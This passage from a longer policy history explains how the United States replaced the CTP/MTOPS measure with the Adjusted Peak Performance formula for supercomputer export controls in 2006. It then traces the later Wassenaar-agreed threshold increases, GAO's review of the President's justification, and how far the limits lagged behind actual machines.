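In May 2003 the House voted to keep the 1997 act, so the Bush administration could not simply drop its controls on computing speed and instead changed how it measured speed. In 2004 the Departments of Defense and Energy assessed the government's own computing needs and ran benchmark tests, and Commerce formed a High Performance Computer Working Group of officials and companies. GAO had recommended such a panel in December 2000. By April 2006 the United States had a new formula, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), and a new threshold of 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT).

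### Why CTP no longer worked

CTP discounts operations on short numbers, then rates a processor at whichever number length gives the highest result. By 2004 even cheap processors had multimedia instructions that carry out several short operations at once. For example, a processor that can complete either two 64-bit operations or four 32-bit operations per cycle is rated on the four short ones. Each counts as two-thirds of a 64-bit operation, so the total is 2.67, a third higher than the processor's 64-bit speed, which is what matters for most scientific work. In its 2006 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that counting short operations overstated the scientific power of such systems by up to a factor of two.

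The formula also failed to separate ordinary machines from vector supercomputers, which worried officials more. A vector processor applies one instruction to a row of numbers, while an ordinary (scalar) processor mostly handles them one or a few at a time. Vector machines come much closer to their peak speed on many scientific problems, but CTP measured only the peak. A collection of mass-market processors could therefore have the same rating as a special-order machine from Cray or NEC that did far more useful work.

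CTP had also become hard to calculate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) notes that clock speeds rose nearly a hundredfold while the formula was in use and the number of logic gates grew at least a thousandfold. Exporters sometimes needed confidential design details to calculate a computer's rating, and even then experts could disagree about the result. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2004) had to publish extra guidance that April for machines with non-uniform memory access, in which every processor can use all the memory but reaches some parts faster than others. CTP used different discounts for shared and separate memory, and these machines did not clearly fit either category.

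### The alternatives that officials rejected

According to the guide, an export-control rating must be easy to calculate, independent of software, open to government audit, and expressed as a single number for each computer. These requirements ruled out most of the ideas GAO had collected in 2000.

The number of processors in a computer depends on how "processor" is defined. Sun's T2000 server, for example, had one chip with eight cores that shared a single floating-point unit, so an exporter could defend counting it as one processor or as eight.

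Formulas that included memory bandwidth or the speed of the connections between processors would have measured useful performance better. But the Bureau of Industry and Security found that every alternative either was hard to define or required even more confidential data than CTP did. Benchmark results depend on software, and according to the guide, a better compiler and careful tuning can sometimes double a program's speed.

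McLoughlin and Fergusson also discuss the idea of allowing exports of fast computers only to countries whose networks were too poor to make much use of them. But those countries might later improve their networks, and buying the computers could be a first step.

Some critics also opposed the move to teraflops. They argued that it replaced one measure of relative speed with another, and that controls on teraflop machines were unnecessary because so few existed that everyone knew who had them.

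### How to calculate APP

The Commerce Department's Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee developed the new formula. The formula uses a two-step calculation that counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of at least 64 bits.

**Step 1: the rate of each processor.** Let *F* be the clock frequency in gigahertz and *FPO* the largest number of these operations that the processor can complete per cycle. Its rate in teraflops is

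*R* = *F* × *FPO* / 1,000

**Step 2: the weighted sum.** The exporter multiplies each processor's rate by a weight *W* and adds up the results:

*APP* = *W*₁ × *R*₁ + *W*₂ × *R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ × *R*ₙ

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. To qualify as a vector processor, a chip needs built-in vector instructions, at least two vector units, and at least eight vector registers that each hold 64 or more numbers. Ordinary processors with multimedia instructions don't meet this definition.

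Each processor in a Cray X1E, a vector supercomputer, runs at 1.13 gigahertz and completes 16 operations per cycle. That gives it a rate of 0.018 teraflops and an APP of 0.9 × 0.018, or about 0.016 WT. An Itanium 2 processor runs at 1.6 gigahertz and completes four operations per cycle, so its rate is 0.0064 teraflops and its APP is 0.3 × 0.0064, or about 0.0019 WT.

The limit of 0.75 WT corresponds to a different peak speed for each type of machine:

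- vector: 0.75 / 0.9 ≈ 0.83 teraflops
- all others: 0.75 / 0.3 = 2.5 teraflops

The guide's ratings for individual processors show how large a machine had to be to exceed the limit:

| Computer | Type | APP of one processor (WT) | Processors needed to exceed 0.75 WT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray X1E | Vector | 0.0163 | 47 |
| NEC SX-8 | Vector | 0.0144 | 53 |
| SGI Altix 3700 | Other | 0.00192 | 391 |
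| Cray XT3 | Other | 0.00156 | 481 |
| IBM BlueGene/L | Other | 0.00084 | 893 |

Officials derived the weights from benchmark results and from how close each type of machine came to its peak speed on important applications. They called the 0.3 weight a rough approximation. It applies equally to machines with very different networks and memory systems, so the formula accounts only crudely for bandwidth, which officials had decided not to measure directly.

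APP also leaves out whole-number arithmetic, which CTP had included. A computer that cannot do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic has an APP of zero, however fast it is at anything else. APP therefore suits simulations of explosions or airflow better than codebreaking, which relies mainly on whole-number and logical operations. The 64-bit requirement later mattered for AI chips too, because they do most of their work on shorter numbers.

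### The same processors with two ratings

How processors are connected can change a system's rating far more than the weights do. A Cray XT3 with 1,024 ordinary AMD Opteron processors, linked by Cray's own network, has an APP of about 1.6 WT, more than twice the limit. A buyer could instead use Ethernet to link 256 servers, each with four of the same processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security rates such a cluster at the APP of its fastest server, which is 0.00624 WT. Both systems have a peak speed of 5.3 teraflops, but the Cray's rating is 256 times as high.

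The same rule applies to InfiniBand and other standard networks. SGI sold a version of its Altix with up to 20 large nodes connected by InfiniBand and Ethernet. If each node had 384 processors, the system would have 7,680 processors and a peak speed of 49 teraflops. Its APP would be 0.74 WT, just under the limit. A separate part of entry 4A003 covered some equipment for linking computers, but only at data rates above 1.25 gigabytes per second.

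Officials carried this treatment of networks over from CTP. It is practical because an exporter usually can't know how many servers a customer will eventually connect, and anyone could buy the servers and the cables. But it means APP measures the computing power one manufacturer has built into one machine, not how much the buyer ends up with.

### Why 0.75 WT

The Bureau of Industry and Security listed four considerations behind the limit: tests and purchases by the Departments of Defense and Energy, the government's ability to control the most advanced machines, the performance that Tier 3 countries could achieve themselves, and fair treatment of comparable products. The first and third roughly correspond to the upper and lower bounds in the 1995 Stanford study. Unlike the Stanford researchers, the bureau gave no figure for either.

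It did point to Chinese clusters on the Top 500 list as evidence of what China could already do. But if those clusters used standard networks, an exporter applying the formula would rate each one as a single server, far below 0.75 WT. To use the clusters as evidence for the limit, officials presumably had to add up all the servers in each one.

The new limit affected very little trade. In fiscal year 2005, Commerce approved 13 license applications for computers under entry 4A003, worth nearly $4.4 million, while total American computer exports were about $46.5 billion. Commerce expected the new limit to reduce applications by about 90 percent, or six applications, over the following six months.

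### From proposal to rule in a year

The United States proposed the formula and the limit to the Wassenaar Arrangement in April 2005. Japan, the only other country that produced such computers, was a partner in the proposal and had its industry test the formula. The members agreed to the proposal unanimously that December.

President Bush notified Congress on February 3, 2006, citing the recommendation of the Departments of State, Defense, Commerce and Energy (Bush, 2006, *Text of a Letter from the President to the Chairmen*). The 60-day waiting period ended in early April, and the rule took effect on April 24, less than five months after the Wassenaar agreement. The United States had taken about fifteen months and a year to adopt the two previous Wassenaar increases.

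It was unclear whether the President could replace the formula without Congress. The 1997 act defined its notice level in terms of CTP, and Commerce Secretary Evans had told GAO in 2002 that only Congress could replace MTOPS. As late as January 2006, McLoughlin and Fergusson thought the new standard might need congressional approval. Bush simply reported the new level to Congress in the new unit. GAO, which had long wanted a replacement for MTOPS, did not object in its review.

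### Old limits in a new unit

Besides the 0.75 WT limit, officials had to change the MTOPS figures in the export regulations for software, technical knowledge, foreign-made computers and sales to particular countries. For limits that the United States had set on its own, the Bureau of Industry and Security looked for a chip with a CTP equal to the old limit, calculated the chip's APP and rounded up.

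| Old limit (MTOPS) | New limit (WT) | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00001 | Lower limit of the anti-terrorism entry, 4A994 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | Licensing policy for North Korea |
| 6,500 | 0.0015 | Computers taken temporarily to Sudan as work tools |
| 12,000 | 0.003 | Computers for Americans in Libya |
| 28,000 | 0.002 | Foreign-made computers with controlled American chips, for Iran and similar countries |
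| 75,000 | 0.04 | Software and technology for making computers |
| 190,000 | 0.75 | Complete computers |

*Some of the limits that the April 2006 rule changed. The Wassenaar members agreed on the last two.*

The conversions are inconsistent. The old limit of 28,000 MTOPS became 0.002 WT, while the much lower limit of 12,000 MTOPS became 0.003 WT. The bureau may have chosen different kinds of chips for the two conversions or made a mistake. The control on foreign-made computers became stricter, since a single 3.8-gigahertz Intel Xeon processor, at 0.00228 WT, was now enough to put a computer over the 0.002 limit.

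The table also shows how much the main threshold rose. At the rate used for the 12,000-MTOPS limit, 190,000 MTOPS would have become about 0.05 WT, so the actual limit of 0.75 WT was roughly 16 times higher. The comparison is rough because CTP discounted additional processors and APP does not. For vector machines, which have three times the weight, the increase was at most about a third as large. The change of unit made the large increase for ordinary multiprocessor machines hard to see.

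The limit of 6 MTOPS is an example of a number that officials updated without reconsidering it. They treated the Intel 386 as the equivalent chip and set the new limit at its APP, rounded up to 0.00001 WT. Strictly, a 386 should have an APP of zero, since it needed a separate chip, the 80387, for floating-point arithmetic. The Xeon in the example above had an APP 228 times the new limit, so the entry still covered practically every computer on the market. That breadth mattered less because the entry restricted sales only to a few embargoed countries and countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism.

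Officials deleted the 500-MTOPS exemption from the requirement to notify Congress instead of converting it. They had overlooked it for eight years, which made the rule stricter than they originally intended, because every computer under national-security controls required a notice before it could go to the military, police or intelligence services of a country that supported terrorism.

CTP remained in the rules on chips for another year and a half. The Bureau of Industry and Security moved the formula from the computer category of the control list to the electronics category, where it still set limits for microprocessors and the technology for making them. One entry covered technology for microprocessors of 530 MTOPS or more, although most new desktop computers were already over ten times faster. A company might therefore have to use APP for a computer and CTP for the processor inside it.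 The bureau removed the last references to CTP and MTOPS in November 2007, after the Wassenaar members had agreed on new rules for microprocessors.

### Errors in the rule

Eight days after publishing the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected four errors. The most serious was a missing "not" in a license exception for technology, which was supposed to cover computers "not exceeding" 0.1 WT. The error would have freed the technology for faster computers and kept controls on the technology for slower ones. The bureau's *Corrections to Rule that Implemented the New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2007) fixed more mistakes the following March, including references to missile controls that the 2006 rule was supposed to remove.

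Neither correction dealt with an error in the rule's explanation of its lower limit for software and technology, 0.04 WT. The rule based this limit on the chips that manufacturers expected to be making by the end of 2007. It gave the example of a dual-core Itanium running at 4 gigahertz, with an APP of 0.0384 WT. But each core of an Itanium 2 completes four operations per cycle, so the formula gives

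0.3 × 4 × 4 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.0096 WT

This is a quarter of the published figure. The published figure would be right for a server with four such chips, or for a chip that completed 16 operations per cycle in each core. If officials did base the limit on a single chip of this design, they set it about four times too high for their stated purpose. The correct figure also puts the chip below the present lower limit of the anti-terrorism entry, 0.0128 WT, instead of at three times that limit.

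### GAO's review of the President's justification

The law required GAO to check the President's report to Congress. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), published on June 30, found that the President's report did not fully cover the three subjects the law required. GAO did not assess whether APP was the best replacement for MTOPS.

Officials had collected a lot of data on foreign availability but could not show how it had led them to choose 0.75 WT over another level they had considered. Defense officials admitted in interviews that they had not documented their method. GAO also criticized their reliance on the Top 500 list, because its entries came from questionnaires and its producers acknowledged that it might contain errors.

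Commerce defended the list, saying that entrants had to submit benchmark results, which the organizers checked at random, and that exaggerating would damage a manufacturer's reputation. Commerce and Defense said that the list agreed with Defense's own tests of comparable systems. GAO answered that the two departments had not documented how many systems they compared, or whether any came from countries of concern. Commerce added that a formal study of foreign availability would have used the same list. GAO disagreed, because such a study would have to apply the legal test of foreign availability.

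GAO's doubts about the list are less convincing than its complaint about the missing records. Of the 500 systems in the November 2005 edition, 360 were clusters, so a few exaggerated entries would not change the conclusion that clusters had become common. But even an accurate list would not explain why officials chose 0.75 WT rather than 0.5 or 1.

GAO found that the President's report had left out two facts relevant to military uses. Officials had identified 15 types of computer that would no longer need a license, at least in their smaller configurations. Commerce had also licensed 29 computers since the 2002 increase with extensive conditions on their export. Under the new limit, companies could sell all but one of those models to countries such as China, India and Russia without a license or conditions. The report instead gave selected examples of military computing and noted that most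 of it ran on machines below both the old and new limits.

Defense replied that a complete list of military uses was impractical because there were too many and the technology changed too fast. The working group had looked instead at the 94 fast computers that the government was using in 2004 for military and nuclear research. Defense argued that controls could not stop an adversary from doing military work on computers and could only deny it the most efficient and reliable machines. It also pointed out that computers lasted three to six years, which meant many of the 29 were already becoming obsolete.

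GAO answered that a computer the United States no longer found useful might still help another country's military. It also noted that the administration had not told Congress that the requirement was impractical or asked to have it changed. Defense officials had suggested that an assessment of selected applications would be more useful, but the President's report did not include that either.

Defense was probably right that no list could be complete, but the 1998 follow-up to the Stanford study had identified well over a hundred. The President's report could also have addressed much of GAO's criticism by using the survey of 94 computers. If it had included what those machines did and how many were above 0.75 WT, Congress could have judged which military work the limit still protected.

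The report did not assess the effect on national security, the act's third subject. It argued that the new limit would preserve the American lead by controlling the most advanced and least available machines. Defense officials told GAO that studying computers with performance between the old and new limits would take too much time and too many resources.

Commerce did not expect the drop in license applications to last. By the time it replied to GAO in June 2006, it had approved two more computers above 0.75 WT for Tier 3 countries, and manufacturers had announced faster multicore processors.

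## Since 2007: increases agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement

The 0.75 WT limit of April 2006 lasted just over five years. Between December 2009 and December 2021, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to raise the limit for computers seven times, and the United States adopted every increase. These increases raised the limit 93-fold, to 70 WT. The last agreement came two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which has made consensus in the Arrangement harder to reach.

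### Seven increases in twelve years

| Limit (WT) | Wassenaar agreement | Report to Congress | US rule published | In force | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1.5 | December 2009 | February 7, 2011 | June 24, 2011 | June 24, 2011 | 18 |
| 1.5 to 3 | December 2011 | March 16, 2012 | July 2, 2012 | July 2, 2012 | 7 |
| 3 to 8 | December 2013 | July 1, 2014 | August 4, 2014 | August 30, 2014 | 8 |
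| 8 to 12.5 | December 2015 | June 1, 2016 | September 20, 2016 | September 20, 2016 | 9 |
| 12.5 to 16 | December 2016 | July 27, 2017 | August 15, 2017 | September 25, 2017 | 9 |
| 16 to 29 | December 2017 | None mentioned | October 24, 2018 | October 24, 2018 | 10 |
| 29 to 70 | December 2021 | January 13, 2023 | February 24, 2023 | March 14, 2023 | 15 |

*The delay is the number of calendar months from the Wassenaar agreement to the date the US limit took effect.*

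The old limit in each rule is the new limit from the rule before, so no increase is missing from the table.

Most of the early increases were a response to multicore processors, which put several processors, or cores, on one chip. The Federal Register's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* (2011) explained the first increase only as a way to keep control of leading-edge computers while freeing older ones. For the second, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2012) said that two leading manufacturers had announced eight-core processors in the spring of 2010, and that it expected makers of fast computers to adopt them as quickly as they had adopted four-core processors in 2009. The Bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2014) added that each core could now do more 64-bit arithmetic. Its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation*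 (2017) justified the increase by the need to track "incremental improvements" in processors, with Moore's Law as the example.

All of these explanations are about what manufacturers were selling. They address the lower bound described in the 1995 Stanford study but not the upper one. The reports to Congress are supposed to cover military uses, but Commerce's published rules give only the date of each report and the new limit it justified.

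### How a proposal becomes a US rule

Member governments propose changes to the common list. Technical experts from the member states discuss the proposals during the year, and the ones that everyone accepts go to the plenary, which usually meets in Vienna in December. The members then commit to adopting the changes in their own laws as soon as possible.

Governments can bring market evidence to these talks. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, for example, the members dropped a control on certain silicone fluids in 2021 after "extensive market research" indicated that countries outside the Arrangement could make or get them.

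In 2005 the United States and Japan jointly proposed the APP formula and the 0.75 WT limit. Commerce did not say who proposed any of the seven later increases, and Wassenaar members keep their discussions confidential. In 2021 the case for 70 WT rested on the needs of member states that manufacture large servers, so one or more of those states probably proposed it.

The cycle is not strictly yearly. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2021), dated December 22, compares the new list with a single list for 2019 and 2020, which means the members made no revision in 2020. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) describes the 2022 plenary as the first since 2019, because of COVID-19. Commerce nevertheless attributed the 70 WT limit to a plenary "meeting" in December 2021, so the members presumably reached that agreement without gathering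 as usual.

Raising the limit in U.S. regulations involves changing the same number in several places. The 2011 rule, for example, also raised the level above which exporters had to report sales to Tier 3 countries, and the limit for foreign-made computers containing controlled American chips. Officials sometimes missed a reference. In September 2016 they deleted a paragraph of entry 4A003 that dealt with equipment for converting analog signals to digital ones, but the entry's national-security requirements still referred to it until February 2023.

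### How much the notice to Congress delays an increase

The United States took seven to eighteen months to put these increases into force. The 1997 act is a likely cause of the delay, because it requires a report to Congress and a 60-day wait for computers but not for the other goods on the list.

In 2014, 2017 and 2023, Commerce published the computer increase together with changes to many other entries. Most of those changes took effect immediately, but the computer increase could not take effect until the 60-day waiting period ended, which delayed it by 26 days in 2014, 41 in 2017 and 18 in 2023. In 2012 and 2016, the waiting period had already ended when Commerce published the rule.

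The act may delay a change by more than the waiting period, because someone has to write the report first. In the two slowest cases, Congress received the report about fourteen and thirteen months after the Wassenaar agreement. The first of these reports also proposed moving Albania and Croatia out of Tier 3, a change that requires a wait of 120 days instead of 60. Commerce put this change and the new 1.5 WT limit in one rule, so the limit took effect 137 days after the report. It had been in force for less than six months when the Wassenaar members agreed to double it again.

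But adoption is slow even without a report. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018) mentions no report to Congress and made the 29 WT limit effective on publication, yet that increase took ten months, longer than four of the others. The 2012 rule also completed some changes to the controls on low-light cameras that the members had agreed on in December 2007. Those changes took four and a half years, even though the act does not cover cameras.

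The European Union adopts Wassenaar changes no faster than the United States. Its 2025 update was based on the Wassenaar list of December 5, 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). *EU updates dual-use control list*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the update took effect on November 15, 2025, more than eleven months after the list's date. Most of the American delay therefore seems to come from the ordinary work of turning a long international list into national regulations.

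Commerce can choose to adopt some agreed changes before others. In August 2022, it adopted four new controls from the December 2021 agreement, six months before it published the remaining changes, including the higher computer limit.

Officials also cited the need for speed as a reason not to ask for public comments first. In 2011 they argued that a delay would cause tension with other Wassenaar members and damage American credibility. By then the agreement was eighteen months old, and they could have collected comments while waiting for Congress.

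### A change in what counts as one computer

In December 2014 the members left the limit at 8 WT but changed how exporters calculate a computer's APP. Previously, exporters had to add up the performance of processors with separate memories if specially designed hardware connected them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) removed this requirement in May 2015 to focus the control on "more capable shared-memory computer systems", in which all the processors can use the same memory.

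For example, a Cray XT3 with 1,024 processors, connected by Cray's own network, had an APP of about 1.6 WT under the original method. Because each processor had its own memory, the exporter would apparently rate the machine as a single processor under the new method, at about 0.0016 WT. A system of this kind would have exceeded 8 WT with around 5,100 processors under the original method, but could not exceed it with any number of processors under the new one.

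For large machines with separate memories, this relaxed controls more than any of the seven increases did. The 1997 act requires a report to Congress when the President changes the performance level, but the level was still 8 WT. Commerce's summary of the 2015 rule mentions no such report.

An earlier change had made the calculation stricter for some chips. From July 2012, exporters had to add together the performance of all the processors and accelerators working simultaneously on the same piece of silicon. An accelerator is a circuit that speeds up certain calculations, such as a graphics processor used for general computing.

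### Why there was less lobbying and auditing

The increases since 2007 attracted much less attention than those between 1999 and 2002, when the computer industry campaigned publicly for higher thresholds and GAO repeatedly criticized the President's reports. Commerce mentioned neither an industry campaign nor a GAO review when it explained the later increases.

One likely reason is that the limit affected few sales. License applications for fast computers were already rare before the switch to APP. Commerce expected that the increases to 16 and 70 WT would not change the number of applications, and that the increase to 29 WT would not change it immediately. The 2015 change in the calculation also removed many of the largest machines from the control.

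The 2018 rule contains a forecast that seems to contradict this explanation. Commerce estimated that unless the 29 WT limit was raised again the next year, it would lead to 600 more license applications a year, which would have given the industry good reason to complain. By comparison, Commerce received 459 applications in fiscal year 1995, just before President Clinton loosened the controls.

Although the next increase took four years, the extra applications probably never arrived. If companies had been filing hundreds of them, raising the limit to 70 WT should have reduced the number, but Commerce expected no change. In its 2023 explanation, Commerce also described the biggest servers as only approaching 29 WT. The forecast was apparently wrong, and the limit affected few machines. Still, the forecast suggests that officials thought applications were few only because they kept raising the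 limit.

The existence of a regular forum is a weaker explanation on its own, because the Wassenaar Arrangement was already revising its list every year when the industry was lobbying Clinton and Bush. But the two presidents could raise the Tier 3 limit through a license exception, so lobbying the White House could be enough. That exception no longer covers computers for Tier 3, and about forty governments must now agree to a higher limit. Companies therefore have more reason than before to supply technical arguments to the negotiators instead of campaigning publicly in Washington.

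The rules contain traces of such contacts, so industry influence may have become less visible without shrinking much. In 2014 Commerce corrected a one-word error that a member of one of its technical advisory committees had pointed out. In 2023 industry groups recommended much higher limits for sharing technology with foreign nationals. For people from Tier 3 countries, the limit rose from 16 to 50 WT for technology to develop and produce computers, and from 32 to 140 WT for technology to use them.

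The lack of audits is harder to explain. GAO's earlier reviews had achieved little, and members of Congress seem to have lost interest. In 2012 Commerce noted that Congress had not contested the increase to 3 WT. In 2017 the President let the Secretary of Commerce send the reports, which may have reduced attention further, but four increases had already taken effect by then. Without published reviews, outsiders cannot tell whether the later reports addressed GAO's objections about military uses and national security.

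### Russia's veto and controls outside the Arrangement

Russia is a member partly because of Western governments' hopes after the Cold War. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a background page by a nonproliferation organization, describes a commitment to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high-technology markets. Negotiations on a successor to CoCom began in November 1993. Since 2022, many members have been trying to keep advanced technology away from Russia, which can block changes to their common list.

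The Arrangement has kept working to some extent. In 2022 the plenary chair reported only that work on the lists had "progressed". In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023), the chair again reported that the members had updated the lists, and they agreed on further updates in 2024 and 2025. But the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) described these updates as incremental. A Russian veto prevented consensus on several additions to the lists, and a growing number of states, along with the EU, responded by adopting their own controls.

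The EU's November 2025 update contained the changes that the export-control regimes had agreed on in 2024, but for the first time it also included other items, as Hogan Lovells explains. The United States has also acted outside the Arrangement, most prominently with its controls on AI chips.

WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024), citing a CSIS analysis, reports that American and European officials discussed more drastic solutions in January 2024. They debated whether to exclude Russia or carry on without it in what the analysis called a "Wassenaar minus one" coalition. Exclusion would be difficult because the group decides by consensus and Russia could presumably object. The Arrangement still held its plenary in Vienna in December 2025, and its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports another round of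 updates to the lists.

Members can get around a veto on a new control more easily than a veto on a higher limit, because they may control more than the common list requires but have committed not to control less. The vetoes SIPRI describes concerned additions to the lists, and there is no sign that Russia has blocked a higher limit for computers. Russia would have little obvious reason to do so, because a higher limit loosens the controls, although it could withhold agreement to gain leverage on another issue.

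As of December 2026, the US limit is still 70 WT, which the members agreed on five years earlier. Any further increase for Tier 3 still requires a report to Congress and a 60-day wait.

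## How far the thresholds trailed the machines

Between February 1992 and March 2002, the United States raised its main computer threshold about 970-fold, from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS, or a doubling roughly every 12 months. Between April 2006 and March 2023, it raised the threshold 93-fold, from 0.75 to 70 WT, or a doubling roughly every 31 months. In both periods the threshold stayed fixed for long stretches and then jumped, so neither average describes what an exporter faced in a given year.

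| Date | Limit | Multiple of previous limit | Months since previous limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1992 | 195 MTOPS | – | – |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | 7.7 | 24 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 4.7 | 23 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 1.8 | 43 |
| March 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 1.6 | 7 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 1.4 | 7 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 3.0 | 3 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 2.2 | 14 |
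| April 2006 | 0.75 WT | new unit | 49 |
| June 2011 | 1.5 WT | 2.0 | 62 |
| July 2012 | 3 WT | 2.0 | 13 |
| August 2014 | 8 WT | 2.7 | 25 |
| September 2016 | 12.5 WT | 1.6 | 25 |
| September 2017 | 16 WT | 1.3 | 12 |
| October 2018 | 29 WT | 1.8 | 13 |
| March 2023 | 70 WT | 2.4 | 53 |

*Each date is the month the limit took effect, except that the dates for 1992 and for 1999 to 2001 are the months in which Commerce published the rules.*

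The rows describe three different rules. The first two show the supercomputer threshold, the next six show the license level for civilian buyers in Tier 3, and the rest show the general limit in entry 4A003. Before 1996 a Chinese buyer needed an individual license for anything above 260 MTOPS, so the January 1996 rule raised the threshold for that buyer 27-fold.

The calculated growth rate also depends on the starting point. GAO described a nearly thousandfold increase in the MTOPS limit over eight years because it counted from 1993, when the limit was still 195. Counting from February 1994, just after the first increase, gives a 127-fold rise over eight years, or a doubling every 14 months.

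The civilian Tier 3 limit stayed at 7,000 MTOPS from January 1996 to July 1999. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, they became five times faster in that time. Over the next 30 months, Presidents Clinton and then Bush announced increases that multiplied the limit by 27, doubling it about every six months. Increases in the later series were also uneven, and the two longest gaps, before the 2011 and 2023 increases, take up more than half of its 17 years.

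Drawing one curve from 1992 to 2023 requires converting MTOPS to WT, and no conversion rate holds for every machine. One of Commerce's conversions implies that the 2006 change of formula raised the threshold 16-fold for ordinary multiprocessor machines. At that rate, the threshold would have kept doubling about every 12 months until 2006 and slowed only afterwards. Its total rise would be about 1.4 million-fold, a doubling every 18 months on average. For vector machines, the 2006 increase was at most about fivefold.

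### Supercomputers, desktops and servers

Whether the threshold fell behind depends on which computers it is compared with. One possible comparison is with the computers on the Top 500 list, which ranks them by Linpack speed.

| List | Fastest computer | 500th computer | US limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 0.06 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |
| June 2002 | 36 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| June 2006 | 281 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
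| June 2023 | 1,194,000 | 1,900 | 233 |

*All figures are in teraflops. The limits are approximate peak speeds for non-vector machines, treating one million MTOPS as one teraflops.*

From 1993 to 2002, the speed of the 500th-ranked computer on the TOP500 list doubled about every 13 months, and the threshold rose slightly faster. The threshold was half the speed of the 500th computer in 1993 and slightly above it in 2002 and 2006. By 2023 it was an eighth of that speed, because since 2006 the speed of the 500th computer had doubled about every 21 months and the threshold about every 31.

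The comparison is rough because export ratings are theoretical and Linpack speeds are measured. It is also misleading for recent years because most of the listed systems consist of many servers with separate memories, and since 2015 exporters have not had to add those servers' performance together. A system far above 233 teraflops can therefore be made entirely of computers below the limit.

Even a limit that keeps up with the 500th computer on the Top500 list may be too low. Goodman and colleagues found in June 1995 that their lower bound of controllability was near the middle of the list, and they expected the bound and the middle of the list to rise together for at least a couple of years. The limit at the time, 1,500 MTOPS, was near the bottom.

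Desktop computers fell further below the limit over time. In February 1993, a desktop workstation could exceed it. In late 1999, a Power Mac G4 ran at a fifth of the civilian limit for Tier 3. By January 2002, it took 36 Pentium 4 processors to reach the limit, and in April 2006 it took more than 300 of the fastest Xeon processors.

Servers with several processors kept reaching the limit. The 28,000 and 190,000 MTOPS limits were only 8 percent and 1 percent above the performance of the servers that officials had in mind, which left almost no room for the next model. GAO found that the forecasts behind the increases of 2000 came from the industry and covered only the next six months. The new notice level could take effect only after a 180-day wait, just as the forecasts ran out.

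A limit can also follow the fastest machine automatically. In *Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a critique of export controls from about 1991, Kuttner describes Intel's proposal to define a supercomputer, for sales outside CoCom, as any computer with more than 25 percent of the speed of the fastest one in commercial service. At the time, that limit was about 500 megaflops, well above the government's proposed levels. The NEC machine that held the speed record until 2004 ran at 41 teraflops, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, so the same rule would have set a limit of about 10 teraflops, some 50 times the actual one. Intel's rule would have freed almost every computer except supercomputers from these controls.

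### How late the increases came

The lower bound in the Stanford study allows a rough estimate of the delay. Goodman and colleagues wrote that multiprocessor workstations had become about a hundred times faster in three years. If the lower bound grew at that pace to reach 4,200 MTOPS in mid-1995, it would have passed the 1,500 MTOPS limit in the autumn of 1994, less than a year after that limit took effect. Officials raised the limit more than a year later, in January 1996.

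The study forecast that the lower bound would pass 7,000 MTOPS in 1997. The limit stayed at 7,000 MTOPS until the summer of 1999, so that increase came about two years late. The 2002 increase probably came a year or two early.

Goodman and colleagues thought some models might become uncontrollable one year after launch instead of two. If this was true of computers generally, the first two threshold increases were later than they appear here, and the 2002 increase was less early.

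### Where the time went

A threshold increase can stall after a product reaches the market, while officials notice it and agree on a response, and while allies, Congress and the rule-writers act. The first stage is the hardest to date; it is unclear, for example, when the first workstation exceeded 195 MTOPS. The later stages can be dated in six cases.

| New limit | First dated sign of a problem | Months until Washington settled its position | Months until foreign agreement | Months until the limit took effect |
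|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 MTOPS | Employee's complaint to Clinton, February 1993 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 7,000 MTOPS | Start of review, February 1995 | 8 | – | 3 |
| 12,300 MTOPS | Follow-up study, April 1998 | 15 | – | 1 |
| 190,000 MTOPS | Industry letter, August 2001 | 4 | 9 months after the US increase | 3 |
| 0.75 WT | GAO's call for a new measure, December 2000 | 52 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 WT | Eight-core processors, spring 2010 | 20, including foreign agreement | | 7 |

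*Each stage starts when the previous one ends. For 12,300 MTOPS, the last column runs to the publication of the rule.*

In four of the six cases, the longest stage was the U.S. government deciding what it wanted. For the 190,000-MTOPS limit, it was the wait for the other Wassenaar members to follow. In the 3-WT case, the American and international decisions are counted together, and they took nearly three times as long as adopting the result.

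Congress's waiting period was rarely the main cause of the lag. The civilian license levels of 1999 and 2000 were not subject to it, and cutting it from 180 days to 60 shortened one of the quicker stages. Adoption after the decision was the slow part mainly in 2011 and 2023, when more than a year passed between the Wassenaar agreement and the report to Congress.

### What late increases cost

The clearest harm from raising a threshold late is paperwork for sales that the government was going to allow anyway. In fiscal year 1995, Commerce denied only one of 459 license applications for fast computers, according to GAO. Two years later, after the increase to 7,000 MTOPS, it denied six of 125. The higher limit seems to have reduced the number of routine cases officials had to review.

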